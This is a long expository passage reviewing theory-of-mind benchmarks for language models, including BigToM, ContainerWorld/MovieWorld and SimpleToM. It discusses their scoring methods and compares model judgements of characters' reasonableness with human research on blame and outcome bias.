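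BigToM is closer to SimpleToM. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built it from 200 story templates, each of which can produce 25 versions. In one template, Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions and misses it in others. BigToM has three main kinds of question:

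- **Forward belief:** given what Noor saw, what does she believe is in the jug?
- **Forward action:** given what she saw, what will she do?
- **Backward belief:** given what she did, and without any statement of what she saw, what does she believe?

A forward action question requires the model to sum over the character's possible beliefs, as SimpleToM's behaviour question does. Backward questions start from the action. In one, Mei wants a pearl and has spotted a promising oyster. An octopus opens the oyster, which is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives to collect the oyster. The model must infer that she still expects to find a pearl.

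Gandhi and colleagues counted a false-belief answer as correct only if the model also got the matching true-belief story right. Otherwise, a model that missed the swap would still get credit for answering that Noor believes the jug contains oat milk.

In stories that didn't state the character's original belief, GPT-4 passed both versions 97% of the time for forward belief, 79% for forward action and 40% for backward belief. The 18-point drop from belief to action is smaller than the 34-point gap for a later version of GPT-4 on SimpleToM. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different stories. But BigToM states explicitly what the character noticed, which may help a model use that character's point of view when it predicts the action.

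People also found backward questions hard, scoring 82% when the character's belief was true and 72% when it was false. GPT-4 got 86% and 53% when the two versions were scored separately. Gandhi and colleagues think that people did poorly because the stories leave it unclear what the character has found out. For example, Mei might have noticed that the oyster was open as she swam towards it.

### ContainerWorld and MovieWorld

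BigToM marks the forward and backward answers separately against an answer key, so it doesn't check whether a model's inferences from actions follow from its own predictions of actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) make that check their main test in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*.

They start from the view that a theory of mind is literally a theory, with one causal model behind both predictions and explanations. They argue that such a theory must be:

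- **coherent**, combining beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict actions
- **abstract**, working in the same way when the surface details change
- **consistent**, giving inferences from actions to mental states that match its predictions from mental states to actions.

This standard differs from both matching people's answers and matching how they reach them. A model could have a theory of mind unlike people's, and wrong by human standards, and still meet the second and third requirements.

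Muchovej and colleagues used ContainerWorld, a world small enough to test all this exhaustively. Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away in the opposite corner. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside either, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He likes at least one of the two fruits. The task is to predict which container he will open.

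There are nine possible pairs of beliefs (three for the box times three for the basket), three sets of desires (he likes both fruits, only apples or only oranges) and nine possible pairs of actual contents, which makes 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 combinations. Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 243 and recorded the probability it assigned to "box" and to "basket" as its next word.

They compared these predictions with a simple rule-based model of human reasoning and with versions of it that left out beliefs, desires or costs. In the full model, Jason walks to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he likes. This is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. In the other 23, or 85%, he opens the box. The actual contents don't affect his choice, because he can't see them.

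GPT-4o's predictions agreed most closely with the full model, so Muchovej and colleagues accept that the predictions look coherent. The test was easy in one respect, because always answering "box" would agree with the full model 85% of the time. But GPT-4o agreed less with the version that always predicts the box, and in some cases it correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room.

The same version of GPT-4o did no better than chance on SimpleToM's behaviour question. A likely reason for the difference is that ContainerWorld states what Jason believes and wants, so the model only has to use this information. In SimpleToM, the model must first infer what the character knows and recognise that this matters. Reminding a model of its own answer about the character's awareness raises its SimpleToM behaviour scores considerably.

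To test abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues retold ContainerWorld as MovieWorld, a story about a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and corresponds to the nearby box. The other starts in 90 minutes, and the long wait for it corresponds to the walk to the basket. Each film is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. The character has beliefs about each film's genre and likes action, romance or both. Every combination in one world has a counterpart in the other.

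A model with an abstract theory of mind should give answers in the two worlds that correlate at close to 1. The actual correlations were much lower for everything except beliefs.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs, desires and contents | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| The beliefs, from desires, contents and action | .78 | .68 to .85 |
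| The desires, from beliefs, contents and action | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from contents and action | .39 | .20 to .57 |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract representation of mental states overall, though its belief inferences may resemble one. The high figure for beliefs could also arise without any reasoning about the character. The prompts state what is really in each container or what kind of film is really showing, and a model that reported these facts as the character's beliefs would give matching answers in both worlds.

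The low figure for actions is also questionable, because the right prediction could differ between the two worlds. Someone who likes apples but not oranges can take an apple from a box that holds both, but a viewer who likes action and dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action-romance, and might sensibly wait 90 minutes for a pure action film.

The wording of the questions may have differed too. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier short version of the study, includes its prompts. The ContainerWorld question asks which container the character *would* take fruit from, but the MovieWorld question asks which screening he *should* go to. A model could read "should" as a request for advice, and good advice depends on which films are really showing as well as on what the character believes.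 If the 2026 study kept this wording, it may explain some of the mismatch.

### From predicted actions to inferred beliefs

The consistency test stays within one world, so differences between the two worlds can't affect it. It uses Bayes' rule, which turns a prediction of what someone would do if they had a certain belief into an inference about what they believe, given what they did:

P(belief | action, desire) = P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief) / Σ P(action | belief′, desire) × P(belief′)

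The sum in the denominator runs over every belief (written belief′) the person might hold, and makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

The numbers in this example are invented. Jason likes apples, dislikes oranges and thinks the basket holds apples. He might believe the box contains apples, oranges or both, and these three beliefs are equally likely at the start. The middle column gives a model's predictions of how likely he is to walk to the basket under each belief. Jason then walks to the basket, and the last column shows what the model should infer about his belief.

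| Jason's possible belief about the box | Predicted chance that he walks to the basket | Inferred chance that he has this belief |
|---|---|---|
| It holds apples | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| It holds oranges | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| It holds both | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The three beliefs start out equally likely, so each inferred chance is the prediction divided by the total of the middle column. For oranges, this is 0.90 / (0.10 + 0.90 + 0.20) = 0.75. If a consistent model is told that Jason crosses the room, it should give about a 75% chance that he thinks the box holds only oranges. If the model, when asked directly, answers that he probably thinks it holds apples, its inference doesn't fit its predictions.

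Muchovej and colleagues did this with GPT-4o's actual predictions and correlated the expected inferences with the ones GPT-4o gave when asked. They also ran an easier check, which doesn't assume that the model follows Bayes' rule. They gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred and looked at whether it then predicted the action it had just explained. In the example, "he thinks the box holds oranges" passes because it leads back to the basket, while "he thinks the box holds apples" fails.

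The 2026 paper reports that GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both worlds. On the Bayesian check in MovieWorld, the 2025 paper by Muchovej and colleagues reports correlations of .57 for desires, .03 for beliefs and .13 for the two together. In ContainerWorld, none of the correlations was positive. GPT-4o did much better on the easier check, passing 83.5% of the time for desires, 81.1% for beliefs and 88.9% for both together in MovieWorld. The 2025 paper calls this "striking agreement", but the 2026 paper expects near-perfect results on this check and counts GPT-4o's as a failure.

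The Bayesian result is the more damaging, but it depends on the 2025 paper's assumption that the model considers all the candidate mental states equally likely before it sees the action. A model might reasonably expect people's beliefs to be true more often than not. Suppose the box holds apples, and the model therefore starts out 80% confident that Jason thinks so, with 10% for each of the other two beliefs. With the same predictions as before, it should end up 47% confident in "oranges" and 42% confident in "apples". Its reasoning would be consistent, but its answers would be far from the 75% and 8% that the paper's formulas give.

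The easier check has a different problem, because no belief explains the character's action in one in six of the belief questions. For example, Jason likes both fruits but walks to the basket, even though the box is closer and he would like whatever was in it. If the score includes these questions, as the description of the method implies, someone whose predictions exactly matched the rule-based model of human reasoning could pass at most 83% of the belief questions, just above GPT-4o's 81.1%. GPT-4o's predictions differ from that model's, so its upper limit could be higher or lower, but a score in the low eighties isn't clear evidence of inconsistency.

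### Would people meet the same standard?

In their 2025 paper, Muchovej and colleagues report no human results for either world. They compare GPT-4o with a rule-based model of how people reason, which is perfectly consistent by construction. They cite 2017 work by Chris Baker and colleagues as evidence that people infer mental states roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. That work supports the general idea but doesn't show that one person answering hundreds of questions about fruit and films would come close to a perfect correlation.

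There are reasons to doubt it. People got more than a quarter of BigToM's backward questions wrong when the character had a false belief. The adults in the director task sometimes failed to use what they knew about the director's view. People might also treat walking fifty steps and waiting 85 minutes longer as quite different burdens, which would lower their correlation between the two worlds.

This matters because Muchovej and colleagues present the three requirements as defining features of a theory of mind. If ordinary adults fell well short of them, we should conclude that the pass mark is too high, since adults do have a theory of mind. A human comparison would probably not excuse all of GPT-4o's shortfall, because it would be surprising if people's inferences about beliefs were almost unrelated to their own predictions, as GPT-4o's appear to be in MovieWorld, where the correlation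 was .03. But without human data, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is unusual and how much comes from the questions and the scoring.

The results also come from a single, old model. Muchovej and colleagues ran the tests in November 2024 on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expect other language models to behave similarly, but leave open whether larger ones might develop a consistent theory of mind. They couldn't test Claude 3.5 because their method needs the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which weren't available for Claude 3.5 at the time.

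## Judging whether the character acted reasonably

In the judgement question, Mary has already paid for the mouldy crisps, so the model only has to judge whether paying was reasonable given what she knew, rather than what the reader knows.

Suppose a shop assistant had warned Mary about the mould and she had paid for the can anyway. Paying would no longer make sense, even though only her knowledge would have changed. A model therefore can't judge both versions correctly unless it takes her knowledge into account.

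A standard way to make this precise is to compare the expected values of the actions open to her:

EV(action) = Σ P(state | her evidence) × V(action, state)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world (mould or no mould), and V measures how good or bad the result would be for Mary. Suppose that good crisps are worth 1 to her after she has paid for them, mouldy crisps −10, and going without crisps 0. If the chance of mould is one in a thousand on her evidence, paying has an expected value of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10), or about 0.99, which is better than going without. The reader is certain about the mould, so by the reader's probabilities paying is worth −10. A model that uses the reader's probabilities instead of Mary's will wrongly judge her purchase unreasonable.

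Gu and colleagues think this question is harder than the behaviour question because a model must first predict what Mary would do and then evaluate it. But the question states the action, so a model may not need to predict it and could judge it directly from Mary's ignorance.

### Scores far below chance

Most models did even worse on the judgement question than on the behaviour question.

| Model | Judgement question (%) | 95% margin of error |
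|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | ±1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | ±1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | ±2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.9 | ±2.5 |
| o1 | 32.5 | ±2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 40.0 | ±2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | ±2.9 |
| o1-preview | 59.5 | ±2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8 | ±2.7 |

A model that guessed would score about 50%. Over 1,147 questions, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,147), or about 1.5 percentage points, so it would nearly always score between 47% and 53%. GPT-4o scored more than 23 standard deviations below 50%, and GPT-5 almost seven. GPT-4o would have scored 84.7% if it had given the opposite answer every time. Of the 21 models, 15 scored clearly below the guessing range, so something in the questions must be leading them to the wrong option.

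The most likely cause is that the model judges the action using a fact hidden from the character. It treats the mould as a reason not to buy the crisps and calls the purchase unreasonable, even though Mary doesn't know about the mould. However, "reasonable" is the correct answer to all these questions, so a general tendency to find fault would produce the same scores.

Being larger didn't help. Llama-3.1-405B scored 10.0%, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6%. Gu and colleagues suspect that the four small models with scores near 50% were guessing. A more capable model may be better at recognising that mould matters to the purchase. If it then fails to account for who knows about the mould, it would be wrong more consistently.

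Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did somewhat better, though still badly, on stories about containers with unexpected contents. These stories resemble the Smarties task, so similar cases may have appeared in the models' training data.

### How people judge accidents

Human judgements are the natural comparison, even though SimpleToM's answer key doesn't come from a survey. But these judgements depend on more than what the character knew.

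Liane Young, Fiery Cushman, Marc Hauser and Rebecca Saxe (2007) wrote stories that varied belief and outcome separately. In one, Grace puts white powder in a co-worker's coffee. She believes it is sugar in some versions and poison in others, and either belief may be wrong. Participants condemned Grace for serving what she thought was poison even when it was sugar. Young (2011) recounts that people also judged Grace more harshly for poisoning someone by accident than for serving sugar, though she meant no harm in either case. If researchers scored models against average human ratings, a model that judged these two cases alike would lose marks.

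Young, Nichols and Saxe (2010), in *Investigating the Neural and Cognitive Basis of Moral Luck*, found that much of this effect comes from the false belief rather than the harm. In their main example, Mitch leaves his two-year-old son beside a bath for a moment, sure that the boy will stay put. People blame Mitch if the boy climbs in and drowns, but hardly blame him if the boy stays where he is. Because the drowning also makes Mitch's belief false, either the harm or the false belief could explain the difference in blame. The researchers therefore added an "extra lucky" version, in which the boy climbs in but is enjoying his bath when Mitch returns.

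Nineteen adults rated how much blame people deserved in 54 scenarios of this kind. Acting on a false belief strongly raised blame even when no harm followed (an effect size of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1). A bad outcome had a smaller effect (0.23). In a separate experiment, students rated false beliefs as less justified than true ones, even when both rested on the same good reason.

Mary is in much the same position as the extra lucky Mitch, because she wrongly believes the crisps are fine and the story mentions no harm. People may therefore be slightly inclined to fault her, as the models are, but these results don't suggest that most would call her purchase unreasonable. Young and colleagues leave open whether it is rational to think less of a belief because it turned out false, or whether this is hindsight bias. If it is hindsight bias, a model that matched people perfectly would share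 that bias.

Older evidence suggests that adults don't endorse all of their own judgements. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students, along with how each turned out. The students rated the same decision as better thought out when it ended well, an effect known as outcome bias. But those who were asked whether the outcome should count said it shouldn't. A researcher who wants a human standard must therefore choose between the ratings people give and the principle they accept on reflection.

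People's judgments also depend on which word the question uses. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that people decide how *wrong* an act was mainly from what the person wanted and believed, but give outcomes far more weight when assigning *blame* or *punishment*. Outcomes can also change what people think the person had in mind. In SimpleToM, "reasonable" refers to the quality of a choice, so answers to questions about punishment would be a poor standard for judging reasonableness.

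Young children judge actions more by their outcomes. Melanie Killen and colleagues (2011) told children about a boy who throws away a paper bag while tidying up, not knowing that a classmate's cupcake is inside. Children who failed a false-belief task were more likely than those who passed to think the boy meant harm, and more willing to have him punished. Children did not credit him with good intentions at high rates until they were seven or eight. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that children take intentions into account first when deciding who is naughty and later when deciding who deserves punishment.

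If the boy were blamed only because of a failure to understand false beliefs, GPT-4o should excuse Mary, because it nearly always recognises that characters like her are unaware. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) offer a better parallel. They found that children can use a person's false belief in moral judgements but often don't, because many of the tasks require a complicated chain of inferences. Models may have a similar difficulty, since their judgement scores rise when a prompt reminds them of what the character knows. A human standard also has to specify an age, because some children old enough to pass the Sally–Anne task would still blame the boy with the bag.

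Adults disagree too. Young and Saxe (2009), in *Innocent intentions*, found that some people excuse accidental harm much more readily than others, and that these people showed more activity in a brain region involved in thinking about beliefs. A test that records only the majority's answer hides this variation. That probably matters little for a yes-or-no question about Mary, but when the question is how much blame she deserves, a model could differ from the average and still be well within the normal human range.

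### What "reasonable" could mean

The main objection to the judgement question is that "reasonable" is ambiguous. Someone could call Mary's purchase unreasonable and mean only that the mould made it a bad buy, without believing that she knew or could have known about the mould.

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished acts that are wrong given the facts, wrong given the person's evidence, and wrong given the person's beliefs. The same distinction applies to reasonableness. In the table, "careless Mary" believes the crisps are fine but has ignored a torn seal.

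| | Given the facts | Given her evidence | Given her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware Mary, normal-looking can | Bad choice | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Careless Mary, torn seal | Bad choice | Unreasonable | Reasonable |
| Aware Mary, warned about the mould | Bad choice | Unreasonable | Unreasonable |

A model that judged everyone by the facts would condemn all three and score close to 0% on SimpleToM. Llama-3.1-405B came close to this, with 10%. Such a low score could mean that the model ignores what Mary knows, which would be a failure to use theory of mind. It could also mean that the model takes the question to be about whether the purchase was in fact a good one, in which case it might use theory of mind well if the question were clearer.

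Gu and colleagues reply that they tried other wordings. In some, they asked whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay, or "wrong or reasonable". In others, they replaced the option "not reasonable" with a word such as "irresponsible", or added "implausible" as a third option. Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored no higher than 30% on any of them.

This shows that the low scores don't depend on the word "reasonable". The option "irresponsible" is especially useful because choosing it means criticising the person and not just the result. A model that was only judging the crisps to be a bad buy should have been less likely to choose it. But "wrong" is ambiguous in the same way as "reasonable", and none of the wordings specifies whether to judge by the facts or by Mary's evidence. The comparison covered only three models.

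The wording of the question could also mislead a model. All the versions that Gu and colleagues list contrast paying with reporting the mouldy crisps, either by stating that Mary paid "and not" that she reported them, or by asking about choosing one "over" the other. Most of them also use the word "chose". Mary couldn't have chosen to report mould she didn't know about, so naming that as the alternative could suggest that she knew. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because people did well on a sample of the questions, but it would still be worth testing a version that mentions only the payment.

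To separate the two readings, researchers could ask of each story both whether paying turned out to be a good choice and whether anyone could fairly criticise Mary for it. A model that answered "no" to both would be judging the choice by the facts but still excusing her. Researchers could also add stories in which Mary knows about the mould. Beginning the question with "Given what Mary knew" would remove the ambiguity too, but the test would no longer be an applied one, because the question would tell the model to consider her knowledge.

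Negligence raises a further difficulty, because ignorance is not always an excuse. Careless Mary didn't know about the mould, but she should have checked. American courts sometimes analyse such cases with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the loss *L* it would guard against multiplied by the probability *P* of that loss:

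*B* < *P* × *L*

Mary, who didn't know about the mould, could have found it only by opening the can in the shop, which is a considerable burden when bad crisps are rare and seldom dangerous. Mitch could have taken his son with him with almost no effort, and the possible loss was the boy's life. By this formula, Mitch was negligent whether or not the boy climbed into the bath.

SimpleToM's filter removed most cases of carelessness, but a few doubtful ones remain. In one, an athlete buys a sports cream that contains a banned substance. Models judged the purchase unreasonable. Some people would agree that a careful athlete should check first, because anti-doping rules generally hold athletes responsible for what they use.

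In another story, William has a large, infected spider bite on his lower stomach, and a colleague invites him to a beach volleyball tournament. In the judgement question, the colleague expects William to accept enthusiastically, which the answer key counts as reasonable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that it was unreasonable, even when told to consider what each person was aware of. Its explanation was that the colleague should have allowed for William not wanting to come, whether or not they knew about the bite. This criticism isn't absurd, and it would apply equally if William were healthy.

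Such cases may explain some of the wrong answers, but they don't explain scores of 10% or 15%, because most of the shoppers in the grocery stories are hard to describe as careless.

### Intention, foreknowledge and control

Studying how models assign blame helps show which features of a situation they respond to. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, October 2026) compared the judgements of 32 models with those of humans on 7,639 questions in Chinese and English. Some scenarios follow classic psychology experiments, and the rest come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

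In one scenario, a general orders a strike during an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to hit. The platoon leader and the soldier who will fire both know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader picks that building, and the strike injures the workers. The model must rate how responsible each of the three is, and how much each is to blame, as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

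A character who causes harm unknowingly may still be to blame. According to a theory of blame by Bertram Malle and colleagues, people consider someone's reasons if they think the person caused harm on purpose, but if they think it was an accident, they consider whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. The general didn't know about the workers but may have had a duty to ask. Unaware Mary had no duty to open the can and no practical way of doing so.

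Grok-4.3 matched the human ratings most often, at 58.0% averaged over responsibility and blame, compared with 25% for picking one of the four ratings at random. Most models matched the human ratings more often for responsibility than for blame, but they were better at ranking people by blame than by responsibility. The human ratings came from two psychology experts, who gave the same rating 86.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two agreed, so the test leaves out the cases where reasonable people are most likely to differ.

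These results are much better than the SimpleToM scores. One possible reason, as with ContainerWorld, is that the artillery scenario states who knows what.

Yu and colleagues also looked inside five open models with between about one and eight billion parameters. They examined five factors that affect human blame:

- intention (did the person act deliberately?)
- voluntariness (did they act freely?)
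- foreknowledge (did they know, or should they have foreseen, what would happen?)
- controllability (could they have prevented it?)
- obligation (did they have a duty to prevent it?).

For each factor, the researchers trained a "probe", a simple classifier that tries to detect the factor from the model's internal activity. They then shifted that activity in the direction the probe had found and checked whether the model's verdict changed as theories of human blame predict. For example, more foreknowledge should lead to more blame.

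Intention and obligation had the most consistent influence. When the researchers intervened 60% or 80% of the way through a model's layers, both factors moved the verdicts as predicted in all five models. Foreknowledge affected both responsibility and blame in the two Llama models, but only responsibility in the two Qwen models. Controllability had the least consistent effect.

This might help explain the SimpleToM scores. Mary's excuse is that she lacked foreknowledge. In this study, "intention" means acting deliberately rather than wanting the bad result, and Mary paid deliberately. A model that gave a lot of weight to deliberate action and little to foreknowledge would therefore judge her harshly.

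The link is speculative, because the models are small and the scenarios differ from SimpleToM's. Foreknowledge did affect both verdicts in Llama-3.1-8B, which was one of the few models to score above 50% on SimpleToM's judgement question, but that score may reflect guessing. The definition of foreknowledge also combines what people knew with what they should have foreseen, so the probe can't show whether a model distinguishes a Mary who knew from one who was careless.

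Training may affect these judgements too. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) studied the Knobe effect. In the philosopher Joshua Knobe's original example, a company chairman starts a profitable programme, knowing but not caring that it will affect the environment. Most people think he harmed the environment intentionally if the effect is bad, but few think he helped it intentionally if the effect is good, even though his attitude is the same in both versions.

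Raimondi and colleagues gave models 80 scenarios of this kind, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one, and asked them to rate how intentional the effect was from 0 to 10. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful effects than for beneficial ones.

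| Model | Difference before fine-tuning | Difference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who rated 20 of these scenarios showed a difference of 3.15, so the two Gemma models ended up with a stronger bias than people. Fine-tuning clearly strengthens the effect. It is less clear whether pretrained models are unbiased, because they gave middling ratings to both kinds of scenario and may not have been responding much to the stories.

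The researchers removed nearly all of the bias by replacing the fine-tuned model's activity at one layer with the pretrained model's. The difference fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B, with only small losses on general benchmarks. They conclude that the bias is located in particular layers, but this may be too strong. Each layer passes on the results of all the layers before it, so the replacement in effect combines the first part of the pretrained model with the last part of the fine-tuned one.

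The Knobe effect can't directly explain the SimpleToM scores, because it is a bias in attributing mental states and models usually get Mary's mental state right when asked. But fine-tuning may also make models react more strongly to any mention of harm, and Gu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models. Researchers could test this by giving SimpleToM to the pretrained versions too, or by comparing verdicts on the milder and more serious versions of the stories. If harm affects the verdicts, models should condemn a shopper more often for buying crisps with fried rats in the bag than for buying mouldy ones, even though neither shopper knows what is inside.

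### Judging Alice and the supermarket

Gu and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary AI judge that has to decide whether a woman named Alice should go to prison. Alice bought carrots at a supermarket and packed them in her husband Bob's lunch. The carrots carried *E. coli*, and Bob died of the infection. The supermarket's carrots were later recalled. If the AI judged Alice as most models judge Mary, it would treat her as though she had known about the bacteria and punish an innocent woman.

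Common-law courts usually require both a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*) for a serious crime. A model acting as judge would be of little use to Alice if it answered correctly that she didn't know about the bacteria but its verdict didn't reflect this.

The case also bears on whether an AI judge should copy human judgements. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, points out that people are more likely to think an act was intentional when they disapprove of its result. A model with the same bias might agree with people more often, but Street suggests that we may want to hold models to a more objective standard, because legal responsibility often depends on intent. Bob's death could make a human or AI judge think worse of Alice than the evidence warrants.

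Whether someone acted reasonably also depends on what they should have known. If routine checks would have found the bacteria, a court could clear Alice and still hold the supermarket negligent, even if nobody there knew about them.

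## Finding the step at which a model fails

When a model wrongly predicts that Mary will report the mouldy crisps, its answer to the mental-state question about the same story helps to show where it went wrong. If it answers that Mary knows about the mould, it has already misjudged what she knows. If it answers that she doesn't, its prediction conflicts with that answer.

First-failure scoring applies this idea to a whole test. It puts linked questions in order and records the first one the model answers wrongly for each story. Gu and colleagues ask about mental state first, then behaviour, then judgement, because they think that reasoning fully about each question involves the one before it.

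### Ten invented stories

The table shows an imaginary model's answers about ten stories.

| Story | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | none |
| 2 | right | right | right | none |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | judgement |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | judgement |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | judgement |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong | behaviour |
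| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | behaviour |
| 8 | right | wrong | right | behaviour |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | behaviour |
| 10 | wrong | right | right | mental state |

The model scores 90% on mental states, 60% on behaviour and 40% on judgement. Its first error is on the mental-state question in one story, the behaviour question in four and the judgement question in three. It answers all three questions correctly in two stories.

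The model failed at judgement at a higher rate than at behaviour, although behaviour has the most first failures. It reached the behaviour question without an earlier failure in nine stories and failed it in four (44%). It then failed the judgement question in three of the remaining five (60%). Raw counts of first failures understate how hard the later questions are because fewer stories reach them.

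The scoring also ignores everything after the first mistake. The model got six judgement questions wrong, but only three of those errors count as first failures. Its correct judgements in stories 8 and 10 get no credit because they don't fit its other answers.

A model that guesses first fails at the mental-state question in half of cases, at the behaviour question in a quarter and at the judgement question in an eighth. Most recent models nearly always get the mental-state question right, so a better comparison for them is a model that does the same and then guesses on the other two questions.

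| Outcome | Guessing throughout | Mental state always right, then guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Fails first at mental state | 50% | 0% |
| Fails first at behaviour | 25% | 50% |
| Fails first at judgement | 12.5% | 25% |
| All three right | 12.5% | 25% |

On SimpleToM's 1,147 stories, a model that guessed throughout would get about 143 wholly right by luck.

### The explicit-to-applied gap

A simpler measure compares two accuracies. The explicit-to-applied gap is

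gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions.

Saxena and colleagues average accuracy on SimpleToM's behaviour and judgement questions to get the applied accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on mental states, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement. Its applied accuracy is therefore about 27.5%, which is 71.9 points below its mental-state accuracy. Its average across all three kinds of question is 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it was almost perfect on mental states and far below chance on behaviour and judgement.

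| Model | Mental state (%) | Behaviour (%) | Judgement (%) | Overall (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 | 51.5 | 71.9 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0 | 69.6 | 3.1 | 57.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 21.0 |

Models with similar gaps can also fail in different ways. Llama and GPT-oss have similar gaps, but Llama does badly on both applied questions, while GPT-oss predicts behaviour fairly well but condemns nearly every character. Improving each model would therefore require working on different things. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model does well, because a model that fails at everything also has one. Saxena and colleagues therefore report both accuracies alongside the gap.

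Asking all the questions about the same stories helps to show that a gap between scores isn't due to the choice of stories. Gu and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from their stories, with replacement, and recalculated the difference between the mental-state and behaviour scores each time. For GPT-5, 95% of the differences fell between 31.4 and 36.8 points, and for o1-preview, 95% fell between 9.5 and 13.4 points.

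The gap is much harder to interpret when the two kinds of question don't depend on the same inference. Saxena and colleagues also calculate it for OpenToM, where it ranges from −0.8 to 8.5 points. In one OpenToM story, Amir likes scarves and watches Diego move one from a basket to a donation bin. The explicit question asks how Amir feels about this. The applied question asks how the basket's fullness changes from Amir's perspective. A model can work out that the basket is emptier without knowing how Amir feels. The first question also has three options and the second has six, so a model that guessed at random would show a gap of about 17 points on this pair.

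### How many stories does a model get wholly right?

Separate accuracies can't answer this, because they don't show whether the mistakes fall on the same stories. The imaginary model got two of its ten stories wholly right. With the same 90%, 60% and 40%, it could have got anything from none to four. If *m*, *b* and *j* are the shares of mental-state, behaviour and judgement questions that a model answers correctly, the share of stories it gets wholly right must lie between

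max(0, *m* + *b* + *j* − 2) and min(*m*, *b*, *j*).

The upper limit applies when the mistakes overlap as much as possible, and the lower limit when they are spread as widely as possible. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the formula gives a range from 8% to 51%, so with an overall score of 69.4%, the model could understand about half of the stories or very few.

Earlier tests dealt with this by scoring sets of answers as a whole. ToMi, the 2019 story set, gave a model credit for a story only if it answered every question about it correctly. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses several types of question that require the same underlying reasoning, to expose models that only seem to have a theory of mind. Scoring whole sets is strict: a model that got each of five questions right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would get all five right only 33% of the time. It also shows that a model's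 answers are inconsistent but not at which step the model first fails, which first-failure scoring identifies by putting the questions in order.

### SimpleToM's first-failure results

Gu and colleagues plot the step at which Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview first fail on each story. A large share of these failures occur at the behaviour and judgement steps, and most models answer every question correctly for only a very small share of the stories.

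The models' accuracies determine roughly how large each share must be. The share that fails first at the mental-state question is 100% minus the score on that question. The same reasoning as before gives ranges for the other shares. The table also includes GPT-5.

| Model | Fails first at mental state (%) | Fails first at behaviour (%) | Fails first at judgement (%) | All three right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
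| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.2 | 39.6–41.8 | 46.0–58.2 | 0–10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 46.1–50.5 | 29.8–49.5 | 0–15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 30.9–33.0 | 40.0–67.0 | 0–24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.5 | 34.1–35.6 | 22.9–60.0 | 2.9–40.0 |
| o1-preview | 4.4 | 11.5–15.9 | 20.2–40.5 | 39.2–59.5 |

The first three models answer every question correctly for fewer than 25% of stories, the share expected from a model that always gets the mental state right and guesses the other answers. Only o1-preview certainly exceeds 25%. For Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first error must occur most often at the judgement step, even though that step comes last.

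The step at which models first fail also depends on the kind of story. In the healthcare stories, models predict the action well but still judge it unreasonable, so they first fail at judgement instead of at predicting behaviour. o1-preview came close to a perfect score on all three questions in these stories and in those about reused branded containers, so a model can get all three steps right.

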